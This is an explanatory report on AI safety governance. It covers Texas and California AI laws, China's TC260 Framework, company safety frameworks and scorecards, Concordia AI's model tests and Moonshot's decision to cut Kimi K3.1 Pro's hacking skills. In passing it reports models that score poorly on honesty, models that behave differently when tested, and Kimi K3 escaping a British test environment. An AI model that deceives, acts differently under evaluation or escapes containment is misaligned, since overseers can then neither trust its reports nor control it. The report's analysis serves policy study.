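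Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, does not require companies to follow NIST's guidance, but following it can help them defend themselves. A company accused of a violation has a defence if it found the problem through its own review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Compliance with another recognised framework, presumably including ISO/IEC 42001, also counts. Companies therefore have a reason to keep records showing they followed one of these frameworks. Because the law refers to the latest version of the profile, the defence would become easier to use if NIST shortened it, without any vote in Texas.

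California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain in them how they use national and international standards. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic published a compliance framework for this law in December 2025, days before it took effect. A law with a deadline and a penalty can evidently get a company to publish a framework, but publication is weak evidence that the company behaves differently.

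The federal government has mostly resisted binding rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome, and the 2026 federal scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary. But according to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

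### Is China's Framework diplomacy or a domestic roadmap?

Chinese developers would be wise to prepare for the Framework's provisions to become binding if TC260 wrote it for Chinese ministries and standards bodies, but they have little reason to expect this if TC260 wrote it mainly to impress other governments.

Some evidence supports the diplomatic reading. TC260 tied version 1.0 to a Chinese diplomatic initiative and publishes official English translations. Version 2.0 calls for international cooperation, such as sharing information about new AI threats. Version 3.0 repeats Xi Jinping's wording on loss of control and came out shortly before he was due to meet President Trump. In September 2026, Concordia AI devoted an issue of its newsletter to what could be learned from the text ahead of that meeting.

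Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly domestic, partly because TC260 released it at China's own cybersecurity week. At the United Nations a week later, China instead presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" that encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0 and would have to follow any resulting standards. Sheehan and Singer think China also wants to lead by example, but they don't see the text as groundwork for a particular international agreement.

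The domestic reading is more convincing overall, because writing dozens of standards takes far more work than producing a translation. But the evidence for it is uneven, since TC260 has produced detailed standards or guides on content, labels and agents, and much less on weapons and loss of control, the subjects that interest foreign governments most. The diplomatic reading is still plausible for those subjects, though a Chinese standard that set a pass mark for shutdown tests would be good evidence against it.

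The CAC may also have a bureaucratic motive for the yearly updates. Geopolitechs sees them as a way for the regulator to keep its influence, and notes that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law after its rules on generative AI. If so, the CAC would have reason to publish a new version every September even if companies ignored the old one.

### What companies have promised

Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By that November, at least 12 companies had one, more than double the number at the start of the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). As many as eight of the 20 signatories still had none, including China's Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

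The scores of 8% to 34% from Stelling and colleagues suggest that the quality of the frameworks was low. Companies also argue about what they promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety information until weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. It had called the first release "experimental", and the commitments don't specify whether experimental releases count.

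Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept promises made to the White House in 2023, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders couldn't tell whether those 11 had kept their promise to protect model weights, because a company may have good security without disclosing how it works.

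The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of company policies with the EU Code also covers how companies govern themselves. The table shows its findings on three questions.

| Company | Who decides on release | Audits in the policy | How staff can raise concerns, according to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, followed by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, of security | Anonymous channels; no retaliation |
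| OpenAI | The leadership, with advice from an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Yes, of security | Through a policy on raising concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Only as an example of a safeguard | Not mentioned |
| Meta | A leadership team, with unnamed members | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
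| xAI | Not clearly defined | Not mentioned | To government agencies, about imminent threats to the public |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | No published framework | No published framework |

A company without a framework can still have rules. The institute reports that Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, which scores well elsewhere, had no written duty to notify anyone outside the company in that situation.

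The similarities are weak evidence that the Code changed company policies, because OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, and the Code became final in July. The drafters probably took some ideas from these companies. xAI published its policy in August and Google DeepMind in September, both after signing the Code, and both policies were weaker on audits than the two earlier ones. This was an early test, a year before the AI Office could enforce anything. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is better evidence that the Code has influenced what companies write, because it goes through the Code's steps in the same order.

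The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also reported that more companies had evaluated their models for severe risks, both internally and with outsiders. But its reviewers found that the tests covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that the outside reviews were far from independent. xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying what it would do if a model crossed one.

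### What tests of the models show

Concordia AI has tested finished models since 2025, so its results don't depend on what companies write about themselves. Its first report covered models from 15 developers around the world. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. The results for honesty were worse. Only four models scored above 80 on the MASK benchmark, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misreport what it can do or has done.

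In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The two reports could both be right, because risk can rise while safeguards improve if models also become more capable. For example, if a model is capable of 20% of the harmful tasks people give it and refuses half of the requests, it helps with 10% of them. If its successor is capable of 80% and refuses three quarters of the requests, it helps with 20%, twice as many despite the better safeguards. Concordia AI also launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the increase.

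The difference between misuse and loss of control is roughly what we would expect if the frameworks were working, since they give developers far more detailed advice on blocking dangerous requests than on building models that accept being switched off. But there are other possible explanations. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb embarrasses its developer in the press, while customers rarely notice a model that behaves differently when tested. It may also be easier to train a model to refuse than to be honest. To isolate a framework's effect, a researcher would compare developers that follow it with similar ones that don't, before and after it came out. But there are few developers to compare, and most of the large American ones have joined several schemes at once.

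Chinese tests give another reason for caution. In late 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 had been warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks since Framework 1.0, more than a year earlier.

### Why did Moonshot limit Kimi's hacking ability?

On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. It planned to publish the weights within two weeks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

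| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it made them because it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The figures fit this explanation, since the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one doesn't. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch.

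TC260's Framework is a poor fit as the cause, though it is an obvious candidate. Its rule on excluding sensitive data covers weapons, not hacking. Version 3.0 warns about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it came out only 39 days before the new model. That left Moonshot little time to make the decision, train two versions and compare them, although it may have known about the warning in advance.

Moonshot's reasoning is closer to the idea of marginal risk in NIST's draft AI 800-1. The EU Code, which covers cyber offence and suggests filtering training data, may also have influenced Moonshot. The company wasn't on the Code's first list of signatories, but the AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

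Moonshot also had several reasons to look careful that had nothing to do with a framework. In July, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was the strongest open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The same month, the American government accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and secretly copying an Anthropic model, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). In August, K3 escaped from a British test environment. Baptista's Reuters report, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), also mentions growing fear of AI-powered hacking.

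If Framework 3.0 had been the main cause, other Chinese developers should have taken similar steps soon after it came out, but at least one did so earlier. Concordia AI reported the staged release of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on 10 September, four days before the Framework appeared. Earlier versions of the Framework or private talks with regulators could have contributed in both cases. A record of Moonshot's internal discussion, or a letter from the CAC that cited a provision, would be much better evidence than the timing.
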